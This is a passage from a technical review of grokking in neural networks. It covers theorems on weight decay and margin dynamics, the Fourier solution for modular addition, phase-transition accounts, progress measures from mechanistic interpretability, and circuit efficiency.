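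They tried this on a 97 × 97 multiplication table, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with 5% of the entries observed. The network fitted the observed entries within about 10 steps and recovered the rest after about a million steps. With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the formula (ln α)/λ corresponds to 230,000 steps, which is a fair estimate given that the theorem is about infinitely large α. The recovery theorem matches the experiment much less well. If its unspecified constant is 1, it requires about 160,000 observed entries, but the whole table has only 9,409.

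### Sliding along the solutions

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, drop the requirements of large initial weights and homogeneity. They study any sufficiently smooth training loss F with a little weight decay, so that the weights obey

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw.

As the weight decay strength λ tends to zero, training separates into two phases. In the first phase, over any fixed length of time, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay, which leads to a set of minima of the loss F. In an overparameterised network, these minima form a continuous surface. In the second phase, which takes time of order 1/λ, the loss gradient holds the weights close to this surface while weight decay moves them along it in the direction that shrinks their norm fastest.

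*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates such a path with a two-parameter model. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits this example. Starting from (−1, 1), training moves the weights straight to the nearest point on the line, about (0, 2), where the model still outputs 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves them along the line to about (1, 1), where the model adds correctly. If F is the squared error, the distance to the line shrinks like e^(−4t) and the distance along it to (1, 1) shrinks like e^(−λt).

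On a straight line, this is the same as the ridge mechanism. The new results also cover curved surfaces, along which a network's features can change. Musat proves that near the surface, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, deviating by an amount at most proportional to the distance from the surface. The loss therefore barely pushes the weights along the surface, and weight decay causes the late movement. In small networks learning modular addition, Musat found that the actual updates best matched the predicted direction while test performance was rising.

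Musat also derives an equation for the first layer alone by assuming that the second layer adapts instantly. Simulating that equation reproduces the delay and the circular arrangement of the number features. The assumption is an unproven approximation, but the simulation shows that norm reduction can organise features as well as shrink them.

Weight decay can shrink a model's norm without changing any of its predictions. Take a model with output w₁w₂x and the training example x = 1, y = 1. Its solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Weight decay moves the weights along this curve from (3, 1/3) to (1, 1), which reduces the norm by more than half while the model computes the same function throughout. Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem concerns optimisation and does not by itself imply any improvement in test loss.

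The second gap is at the end of the path. The theorem assumes that the solutions form a smooth surface, without corners or crossings. In diagonal networks and matrix completion, smoothness can fail where weights vanish or matrices lose rank, which is exactly where sparse or low-rank solutions lie. Boursier and colleagues can therefore follow the drift near well-behaved solutions, but they cannot prove that it reaches the solutions that explain the good test performance. In their experiment on a 20 × 20 table of rank 3, the drift did reach such a solution, with all but three of the recovered matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its component patterns, decaying towards zero.

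Musat proves that such singular points are absent for almost every choice of training labels, but labels generated by a simple rule can be among the exceptions. In a diagonal network with n training examples, any solution that fits the training data using fewer than n inputs is singular. A sparse target that depends on fewer than n inputs always allows such a solution, whereas random labels almost never do.

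Boursier and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' regression runs seem to contradict this, but the training loss in those runs was low but not zero, so the remaining error could still change the features. Once the loss is exactly zero, any later improvement needs another force, such as weight decay.

Label noise can also move a network from a solution that only fits the training data to one that generalizes, without any weight decay. Lyu and colleagues prove this for diagonal networks trained on a sparse regression target, with fresh random noise added to the label at each step. The network first reaches a solution with zero training loss and a large test loss. It is still there after a number of steps of order 1/η^1.5, where η is the learning rate, but over times of order 1/η² it drifts towards the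 true target. With η = 0.001, these times are roughly 30,000 and a million steps.

### Other penalties

Weight decay penalises the squared norm, which is only one way to favour simple solutions. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replace it with a general penalty of strength λ. If the loss is steep enough around the starting point, the network first fits the data without moving far. Their theorem puts the further wait at

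R² / (ηλδ) steps,

where R is the distance from the fitted weights to the nearest minimum of loss plus penalty, and δ is a tolerance. By then, the penalty is at most about δ above the lowest value possible for an exact fit. Halving either the learning rate or the penalty strength doubles the wait, as it does with weight decay.

Whether a model generalises long after fitting its training data depends on the penalty. For a sparse linear target, penalising the sum of absolute weights leads to generalisation because, with suitable inputs and enough examples, the target is the solution with the smallest sum that fits the data. Weight decay on the same linear model also produces an abrupt late change in test error, but the model does not recover the target. A deeper linear network needs no explicit penalty because gradient descent on it favours sparse solutions.

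Notsawo and colleagues trained a network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 and obtained grokking with each of three penalties: weight decay, the sum of absolute weights, and the nuclear norm, which adds up a matrix's singular values and favours low rank. Under the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even as the network generalised, so that norm is an unreliable sign of progress when training minimises something else.

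### Why classification is different

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues requires the training path without weight decay to stay bounded. This is reasonable for regression, where the output has to match a specific number. But once a classifier trained with cross-entropy classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, so its weights grow without limit. No finite weights minimize the loss, so there is no surface of solutions for the weights to reach and then move along.

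A single weight w with loss e^(−w) shows the problem. Without weight decay, w grows like the logarithm of time. With weight decay λ, w stops where e^(−w) = λw, at about 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and 11.4 for λ = 0.000001. As λ tends to zero, this stopping point grows without bound, whereas in regression it approaches a fixed solution. The original grokking experiments were classification tasks, so this restriction excludes a central case.

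Lyu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by following the direction of the weights instead of their position. Earlier work showed that gradient descent on homogeneous classifiers approaches a KKT point of the margin problem even without weight decay, so grokking remains possible, but it can be extremely slow. When Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay from a network learning addition modulo 97, test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% between times of roughly 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. They could simulate this only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. With weight decay, the same network generalised at about 10 million steps.

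### Overfitting in one step

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves a classification result that does not require weight decay. The data form four Gaussian clusters. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin belong to one class, and the other two, on a perpendicular axis, belong to the second class. No linear classifier can separate the classes, because each class is symmetric about the origin. A small fraction of the training labels are wrong.

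After one step of gradient descent, a two-layer network is approximately a linear classifier. It fits all n training labels, including the wrong ones, while its test error is close to 50%. It can fit arbitrary labels because the inputs have so many dimensions that the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another. Over the following steps, the neurons align with the cluster centres. From about Cn^0.01 to √n steps, where C is a large constant, the network still fits every training label and its test error is almost zero.

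The proof does not show a long delay before generalization. It establishes failure only at step 1, and the n^0.01 factor in the time to generalize is only 1.15 for a million examples. It also gives no guarantee beyond √n steps. The data must meet severe conditions, which together require the number of input dimensions to exceed a constant times n⁵, or ten billion for 100 examples if the constant is 1. Still, the result proves that a network can go from useless to useful features while its training accuracy stays at 100%.

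### Which parts of grokking the theorems prove

A complete proof of grokking must show that a model fits its training data early, keeps failing on new data long afterward, and eventually generalizes. The ridge regression theorem proves all three for a linear model. Results for nonlinear networks vary in how many of the three they prove.

| Result | Early fit | Lasting failure | Eventual success |
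|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, general theorems | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| Lyu and colleagues, matrix completion | Proved | Proved | Proved, without a date |
| Lyu and colleagues, noisy labels | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Boursier and colleagues | Proved if the first phase ends at zero loss | Not proved | Not proved |
| Musat | Assumed | Not proved | Not proved |
| Notsawo and colleagues, general theorem | Proved | Not proved | Only if the penalty suits the task |
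| Xu, Wang and colleagues | Proved | At step 1 only | Proved up to √n steps |

The most general theorems prove the least about test performance. They cannot prove more without assuming something about how the training data relate to new data, and misgrokking shows that the same dynamics can ruin a good solution. The complete proofs succeed because their targets are sparse or low-rank, and a preference for small norms is already known to recover such targets. None of these theorems proves that this preference also recovers modular addition.

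## Theories of which features emerge in modular arithmetic

Some networks with small weights perform modular addition correctly using cosines and sines. Researchers found this solution inside trained networks before they could explain why training leads to it.

### The Fourier solution

Choose a prime modulus p and a whole number k between 1 and (p − 1)/2, the frequency. Assign each number a the angle 2πka/p. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and a sum that passes p only goes round the circle again, so the remainder comes out right automatically. A network that holds the cosine and sine of each angle can find those of the total from the addition formulas:

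cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

The network can then score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p. The score is 1 for the correct remainder and lower for every other candidate.

With modulus 5, 3 + 4 equals 2. At k = 1, each unit corresponds to 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the angle of 2.

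| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but the lead can be tiny. With modulus 97 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score 0.998. Summing the scores over all 48 frequencies gives 48 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other.

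The addition formulas require products, and a two-layer network only adds its inputs before applying an activation function. Squaring supplies the products, since (s + t)² contains 2st. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a study from Yale University, worked out the result for a hidden unit with input weights cos(ωa + φ) and output weights cos(ωc + 2φ), where ω = 2πk/p and φ is the unit's phase. Its contribution to the score of c is proportional to

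cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only cos(ω(a + b − c)) in the square brackets is useful. The other two terms depend on φ, and they cancel when many units have phases spread evenly round the circle. The factor in front does not cancel. If all frequencies are equally represented, the total score is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·1[c = a + b] + (p/4)·1[c = 2a] + (p/4)·1[c = 2b],

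where 1[…] is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer scores 1.5, the false peaks at 1 and 3 score 0.25, and the remaining two answers score −1. The network is therefore right despite the false peaks, and larger weights make it as confident as required.

### Fixed features against small weights

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why a network in the lazy regime does not learn this solution. A lazy network behaves like a kernel method, which fixes a measure of similarity between inputs before training and predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

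In their argument, each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its position, and the random starting weights treat all positions alike. The method must therefore do equally well, on average, on the real addition table and on every scrambled table made by renaming its rows, columns and answers. But given n training examples, a kernel method can only combine n fixed functions, which are too few to approximate so many different tables.

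The theorem states that, for some constant C, any such method trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of predicting zero everywhere. C could be a small fraction, so the theorem is weaker than Mohamadi and colleagues suggest when they say at one point that such methods need nearly all the data. A second result concerns a regression version of the task, in which the network receives a, b and c and must output p if a + b = c and zero otherwise. It shows that a sufficiently wide lazy network can still fit its training data exactly.

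Outside the lazy regime, they measure a network by its largest absolute weight, a norm that earlier work had linked to AdamW, an optimiser common in grokking experiments. Suppose a network has between 8p hidden units and some fixed multiple of p, fits its training pairs, and has nearly the largest margin possible for its largest weight. Then its error rate on the whole table is at most about

√(p^(5/3) / n),

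leaving out constants and logarithms. The share of the table it needs thus falls like p^(−1/3) as the modulus grows, whereas a kernel method's share stays fixed. In the regression version, about p² of the p³ possible triples suffice. The proof needs a small-weight solution to exist, and Mohamadi and colleagues build one by hand from cosines and sines, with 8p hidden units and no weight larger than 1.

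The separation appears only for large moduli. With every constant set to 1 and p = 97, the bound still allows a 47% error rate after training on the entire table.

There is also no proof that gradient descent finds these networks. Mohamadi and colleagues support that step with experiments in which they added a tiny penalty on the largest weight and found that its size after training did not grow with p. The theorem they cite about gradient descent concerns the ordinary weight norm and guarantees only a KKT point, whose margin need not be close to the largest possible. Their lower bound for kernel methods is on squared error, and a model can have a large squared error and still rank every right answer first, so it remains open whether a kernel method must misclassify.

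### From random features to frequencies

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) studies how a network gets from one regime to the other. The version presented at ICLR, *Li2* (Tian, 2026), is named after three stages of training: lazy, independent and interactive. The network has two layers and trains on squared error with weight decay λ.

In the lazy stage the hidden units keep their random features, and the output layer learns to fit the labels from them. Let F hold the hidden activations, with one row per training example and one column per unit. Let Y hold the one-hot labels and V the output weights, and subtract the average from each column of F and Y. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer is

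G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ.

At the start V is random, so G is mostly noise. If the output layer later fitted the labels exactly, Y − FV would be zero and the hidden units would receive no gradient at all. Weight decay prevents an exact fit. For a wide network with weak weight decay, Tian shows that the gradient left over is approximately proportional to

λYYᵀF.

Tian calls this gradient "leaked". For each unit and each training pair, YYᵀF adds up the unit's centred activations over all training pairs with the same answer. This reinforces any accidental tendency of the unit to respond similarly to those pairs. The gradient has a factor of λ, so weaker weight decay slows feature learning.

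In the independent stage, each unit's part of this gradient depends only on its own activations, so the units learn separately. A unit with weights w climbs the energy function

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X holds the inputs and σ is the activation function. On the full addition table, this is half the sum over answers c of (S_c − S̄)². Here S_c is the unit's total activation over the p pairs with answer c, and S̄ is the average of these totals. The energy is high when a unit responds much more to some answers than to others.

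A short calculation shows why single frequencies maximise it. Suppose the unit gives weight u_a to the first number and v_b to the second. With a linear activation all the totals S_c are equal, because every number occurs exactly once in each position among the pairs with a given answer. The energy is then zero. With a squared activation, S_c also contains

2 Σₐ u_a v_(c−a),

which is a convolution, and a Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate product at each frequency. The energy becomes proportional to the sum over nonzero k of |û_k|²|v̂_k|², where û_k and v̂_k are the strengths of frequency k in the two sets of weights. For weights of fixed total size, splitting them evenly between two frequencies gives half the energy of using one.

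Tian proves that for odd p and a squared activation, every local maximum of the energy is a single frequency. These maxima all have height p/16, so the starting weights determine which one a unit reaches.

Training on part of the table distorts the energy function. Tian's sample-size law states that the single-frequency maxima survive, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training pairs is at least a constant times

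p log(p/δ).

The required share of the table shrinks roughly like (log p)/p, and the boundary between success and failure in Tian's experiments followed this trend. But the law guarantees only that good maxima exist, and training may still find others. With p = 127 and 3,225 training pairs, a fifth of the table, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to Fourier features, while a rate of 0.005 led to a memorising solution with higher energy. Tian's p log p can be smaller than the p^(5/3) of Mohamadi and colleagues partly because their bound covers every fit with a nearly maximal margin, while his law guarantees only that good solutions exist.

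In the interactive stage, the units begin to affect one another, and those with similar activations push each other apart. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the gradient changes so that the energy has maxima only at the frequencies it hasn't learned. Without this change, many units could learn the same few frequencies.

Tian tested the theory with modulus 71 and 2,048 hidden units, training on 2,016 of the 5,041 pairs. The network fitted the training pairs both with weight decay of 0.0002 and with none, but it later generalised only with weight decay. The gradient reaching the hidden layer was larger with weight decay around epoch 100, and the output weights made their large changes before the hidden weights did, as the theory predicts.

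Tian calls weight decay a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. The hidden layer can also learn while the output layer is still fitting, if the fit takes long enough, which is how Tian explains the grokking that Kumar and colleagues obtained without weight decay. A better test of the theory is its suggestion to start the output weights at zero, which removes the noise from the earliest gradients. This change sped up feature learning, by as much as tenfold in deeper networks. The theory does not yet predict how long each stage lasts, so it gives no formula for the grokking delay.

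### Competition inside a unit

Tian's energy function favours no frequency over another. He and colleagues explain how a unit comes to pick one, for networks that start with very small weights and train with cross-entropy. At that size the frequencies within a unit do not influence each other. For one frequency, let α and β be its strengths in the input and output weights, and let D be twice the input phase minus the output phase. Then, approximately,

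dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

The mismatch D shrinks to zero, which produces the doubled phase in the Fourier solution above. Stronger frequencies grow faster, so small initial advantages become decisive. If D = 0 and α = √2β, the solution is β = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t), which becomes infinite at a finite time. If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only elevenfold when the stronger one diverges. The equations stop applying once the weights are no longer small, but by then the stronger frequency dominates the unit.

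He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest phase mismatch dominates with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism. The proofs assume squared activation and training on the full table, which leaves no held-out pairs on which grokking could occur.

For grokking itself, they rely on an experiment with modulus 23, 75% of the table and weight decay of 2.0. The network memorised its training pairs by about step 2,200, when test accuracy was around 70%. Their network treats a + b and b + a identically, so it also correctly answered every test pair whose mirror image was in the training set, which is about 72% of test pairs at this split. It got every other test pair wrong, so the 70% accuracy did not reflect substantial generalisation.

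At that point a dominant frequency had started to emerge in the units, along with noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the noise while the dominant frequencies kept growing, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000 the weight norm declined and test accuracy rose slowly to 100%. In this run, the late phase mostly refined features that had formed during memorisation. This does not fit well with the lazy-regime accounts, in which features should still be close to random when training accuracy reaches 100%. The small modulus and large training share may explain the discrepancy, since Mohamadi and colleagues measured very little feature change before their own networks fit the training data.

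Later in 2026, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) gave a proof that covers held-out pairs. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, a prime modulus of at least 101 and a specially structured training set of nearly half the table. If the network is wide enough, it keeps every training pair correct while held-out accuracy rises from zero to one. Over the same period, the share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b rises by about ten percentage points. The theorem assumes specially constructed starting weights and an update rule whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is. The paper does not prove that training from random weights ever reaches such a starting point. In experiments with modulus 31, all 20 randomly initialised runs showed the same pattern, with held-out accuracy passing 90%.

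### Features that appear by a jump

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, add noise to the gradient and study the distribution of weights that training eventually reaches, not how the weights change over training time. They examine how this equilibrium distribution changes with the amount of noise, the amount of data or the width of the network.

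In a first-order phase transition, such as vapour condensing into water, a new state appears at a distance from the old one and the two coexist for a while. Rubin and colleagues find the same behaviour in a two-layer network for modular addition. Let Φ be the squared strength of one frequency in a unit's input weights, taken to be equal for both numbers. Up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of its probability is

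Φ − ua²Φ² + (γ/3)Φ³.

Here a measures the network's remaining error, u increases as the noise falls, and γ is the strength of an extra penalty that Rubin and colleagues chose because it simplifies the calculation. The most probable values of Φ minimize this expression. For small Φ the first term dominates, so a small amount of a frequency is always less probable than none. As u grows, a second minimum forms well away from zero. When it becomes as low as the minimum at zero, some units switch to it. Their switching lowers a, which weakens the squared term and keeps the other units from switching, so the network contains both kinds of unit for a range of noise levels.

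With modulus 401 and 1,000 hidden units, they calculate that this mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The network's error drops by 30% between these two values.

This explains why a feature can appear suddenly as conditions change, but not why learning is delayed when conditions are fixed. To make the problem solvable, Rubin and colleagues replace the training set with the full table, which they acknowledge removes the gap between training and test performance. The kind of transition is also disputed. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points to a rival account in which training relaxes slowly, as glass does, without any phase transition, and argues that a delay followed by a sharp reorganisation is not enough to decide between the two accounts.

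### How the proofs use symmetry

In modular addition, raising either number by 1 raises the answer by 1 anywhere in the table. The Fourier solution follows from this regularity, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. For each first number x, they form a matrix recording which answer goes with each second number. On the full table, this matrix is a shift by x places, up to a constant. All the shift matrices have the same eigenvectors, which are the Fourier modes. Wang and colleagues therefore derive from the data the Fourier expansion of the weights that He and colleagues use from the outset.

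Leaving out cells at random breaks the regularity only mildly. Wang and colleagues show that the early gradient then equals the symmetric gradient plus zero-mean noise, and their bound on the noise's variance falls as 1/p³. Giving random answers to a tenth of the training pairs weakens the useful part of the gradient by only a tenth. In their experiment with random answers, a network with weight decay of 0.0001 learned both the rule and the wrong answers, while one with weight decay of 0.0005 learned the rule and dropped the wrong answers.

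The lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues depends on one-hot inputs. If each number is instead given as a point on a circle, renaming the numbers changes which ones are close together, so the argument about scrambled tables no longer works. The conclusion also fails when the inputs already contain suitable cosines and sines. Building periodicity into the network helps in a similar way. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two hidden units with a sine activation can represent the task exactly. Any sine network with a fixed number of units that fits its training data needs only about p examples to generalize, up to logarithmic factors. That is close to the minimum for any learner that treats all answer labels alike.

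Rubin and colleagues also need p to be prime, so that multiplying every number by a constant can turn any frequency into any other. A single quantity a can then describe the error at every frequency. This fails with modulus 12, because frequency 4 has only three distinct angles while frequency 1 has twelve. Their errors could then differ, and the calculation would need an equation for each type of frequency.

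Tian's theorem extends to other groups, whose operations, like modular addition, can always be undone. In groups where order matters, matrices replace the single frequencies, and the sample-size law gains a factor of d² for features built from d × d matrices. For permutations of five objects, d can be as high as 6. Even at d = 4, with the unspecified constant set to 1, the law requires about 9,200 of the 14,400 pairs, or 64%. Power and colleagues needed only 25–30%, so the law may greatly overestimate the data needed for this group.

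The calculation behind the single-frequency maxima starts by assuming that each number occurs equally often with every answer, which a group operation guarantees but other operations may not. The polynomial x³ + xy² + y, on which the 2022 network never generalised, is not a group operation. Tian derives the energy function without assuming a group, and it applies to any inputs and labels. But nobody has a general description of its maxima, so it can't be used to predict which features a network would learn from photographs or text.

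## What measurements inside trained networks show

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found the Fourier solution by reverse-engineering a small transformer that had already grokked. They then checked earlier points in training and found that this solution had been growing for thousands of epochs while the test loss stayed flat.

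### Identifying the computation

The transformer had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from about 3,830 input pairs, 30% of all possible pairs. Every training step used the whole training set, with strong weight decay. The network fitted its training pairs early but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs.

Nanda and colleagues took a Fourier transform of the features that the network assigns to the numbers 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they called the key frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, were enough to reproduce the matrix that turns the activity of the 512 hidden neurons into scores for the 113 answers, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along those directions, the neurons' activity closely matched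 the cosine and sine of the sum's angle, as the addition formulas require.

A network can contain a pattern without using it, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing frequencies. They wrote the network's scores as a sum of waves in the two input numbers and set chosen waves to zero. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving every answer the same probability.

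These tests are strong evidence about how the finished network gets its answers, because they intervene directly on its computation. They cannot show why the network learned this computation or why it took so long, because they leave training unchanged.

### Progress during the plateau

A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily during training while test accuracy stays flat. Nanda and colleagues built two from their removal tests. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, so it measures how well the Fourier solution works on its own. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies. There is no reason to expect memorised answers to be concentrated in the five key frequencies, so removing those frequencies should disable the Fourier solution but leave the memorised answers intact. A rising excluded loss therefore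 means the network is relying less on memorised answers for the training pairs.

The two measures split the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

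A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation. By this account, the Fourier circuit was largely in place before test performance improved, but memorised answers still interfered with it on new pairs. Performance improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The sum of squared weights fell gradually while the circuit formed and sharply during this removal, which fits this explanation.

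Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated the measurements on 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. On average, restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before. The order of events therefore holds beyond the original network. But they interpret the rise in excluded loss as the removal of memorised answers, which Nanda and colleagues place mostly in the cleanup phase that follows circuit formation, so the two phases probably overlap.

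On some tasks, these measures give almost no early warning that test loss will fall. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. Restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs. During the plateau, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start.

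Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by another method. They raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. In one run, these changes had no consistent effect during roughly the first 5,000 epochs. After that, raising the weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner and lowering it caused a delay, in proportion to the size of the change. This consistent effect began at least 3,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 95%. However, the runs were not typical of the task, since only 177 of 1,000 candidates generalised, and Lin and Wang analysed 30 that had a long plateau and a sharp rise.

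### The case against random wandering

A flat test curve could also mean that nothing useful is happening. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe a "stumbling in the dark" hypothesis, in which noise moves a network among the many solutions that fit the training data until it happens to reach one that generalises.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested the idea of random search on sparse parity, a task that seems to require it. The label is the product of k unknown bits of the input, each +1 or −1. With 50 input bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits. A guess with two bits right and one wrong predicts the label no better than chance, so partly correct guesses can't guide a search.

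Small networks nevertheless learned the task, but not in the way a random search would. A random search's first success is most likely to come on the first try and less likely to come on each later one, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. The time to success depended heavily on the starting weights and very little on which random examples the network then received. More neurons should also speed up a random search by allowing more guesses at once, but making the network wider eventually stopped helping.

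Barak and colleagues attribute the success to the gradient, which distinguishes relevant bits from irrelevant ones even when accuracy does not. Suppose there are five bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A single neuron with all five weights set to 1 outputs the sum of the bits when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Let the loss be minus the label times the output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the first step with learning rate η raises the weights on the first two bits by 0.1875η and lowers the other three by 0.0625η. This neuron cannot compute the product, but its gradient already separates the relevant bits from the others. With more bits the difference is smaller, so training must average over more examples to detect it.

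They also prove, for a simplified network, that steady growth of the right weights can leave accuracy flat. The network splits the input into k blocks with one relevant bit each, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight w obeys

dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t).

The other weights stay at 1. If each block has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant bits together contribute noise of size 100, and the error falls below 49% only when w reaches about 35. That happens at t = 0.97, and the error is zero just before t = 1. The network spends 97% of its training time at near-chance accuracy, although w grows throughout.

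Most of these experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the network had no training set to fit and could not grok in the usual sense. Barak and colleagues did observe grokking on sparse parity when they reused a limited set of examples. Their results are direct evidence against random search, but less direct evidence against random wandering among solutions that already fit the training data. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues adds evidence against such wandering, because it grokked even though it trained on the whole training set at every step and so had no noise from random batches to move it around.

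### Dense and sparse subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the neurons responsible for grokking on sparse parity. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of 40 bits each, where the label was the parity of three of those bits. At each stage of training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before the transition, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, they depended on only six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

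Merrill and colleagues identified these neurons at the end of training, then traced them back through it. Their average norm was about the same as the other neurons' until shortly before the transition. It then grew rapidly while the other neurons' norm shrank, and the other neurons alone became worse at reproducing the network's predictions. The total weight norm would not show this, because it combines the growth of a few neurons with the decay of hundreds.

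Merrill and colleagues describe grokking as competition between a sparse subnetwork and a dense one. Their measurements show the sparse subnetwork replacing the dense one, but they did not block the growth of the sparse neurons to see whether the dense ones would then persist. The dense subnetwork may also do more than memorise. In a separate test on modular addition, their transformer could already answer held-out pairs when the same two numbers appeared in reverse order in the training set, as in the run by He and colleagues.

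### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a reason why a generalising circuit replaces a memorising one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for the right answers from a small parameter norm. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as those scores grow, while weight decay penalises the norm needed to produce them. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit can lower the total loss, even when training accuracy is already perfect.

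Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each table. Test loss fell late if the correct table was more efficient and slower to learn. It fell at once if both tables were learned equally fast, and never fell if the correct table was less efficient.

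The theory implies a critical dataset size. A memorising circuit must store each new example, so it needs more norm as the dataset grows. A circuit that follows the rule already gets new examples right and needs no extra norm. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising takes one unit of squared norm per example and the rule takes 1,500 in total. Memorising then needs less norm than the rule below 1,500 examples and more above. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should not change the critical size.

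Varma and colleagues tested the claim about norms by training transformers on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers can only memorise, and as the dataset grew, they needed a larger norm to produce the same scores. Networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier solution needed the same norm at every dataset size. Efficiency varied a lot between random starts for both kinds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

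They also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that already generalises goes back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples. They trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full table, then continued on a subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The only change was the removal of examples, whereas networks often forget old skills because they train on new data. The predictions of a sharp threshold and its independence from weight decay could easily have failed, so their success is the best evidence for the theory.

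Circuit efficiency and the theorems of Lyu and colleagues on small weight decay both predict solutions that depend on the training data and not on the exact strength of the decay, so evidence of this pattern does not single out circuit efficiency. Circuit efficiency can be seen as a version of the same preference for small norms, applied to a choice between two known solutions.

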